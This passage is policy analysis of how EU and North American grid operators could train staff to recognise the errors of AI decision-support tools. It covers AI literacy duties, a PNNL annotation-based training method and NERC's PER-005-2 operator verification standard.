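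Every TSO in the EU that uses AI must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, though it need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. PNNL has designed training in which people learn how well a machine-learning tool performs by sorting and annotating examples it classified correctly and incorrectly. A TSO could do the same with the mistakes its own tool made on past cases, so that operators would know what the tool's errors look like before they encounter one on shift.

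### North American reliability rules

NERC's training standard, PER-005-2, is the most relevant rule in North America. It requires companies that run the transmission grid to list the real-time tasks that matter for reliability and to verify that their operators can perform them. When a company adds or changes such a task, it has six months to verify that its operators can perform it. Some companies must also use simulators for emergency training.

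A tool that changes how operators manage congestion would arguably change the task, which would give a utility a reason and a budget to test every operator who uses it. That would solve much of the problem of getting operators released from shift. But the standard has no requirements for AI advice, so a utility could verify an operator on ten congestion problems in which the tool was always right.
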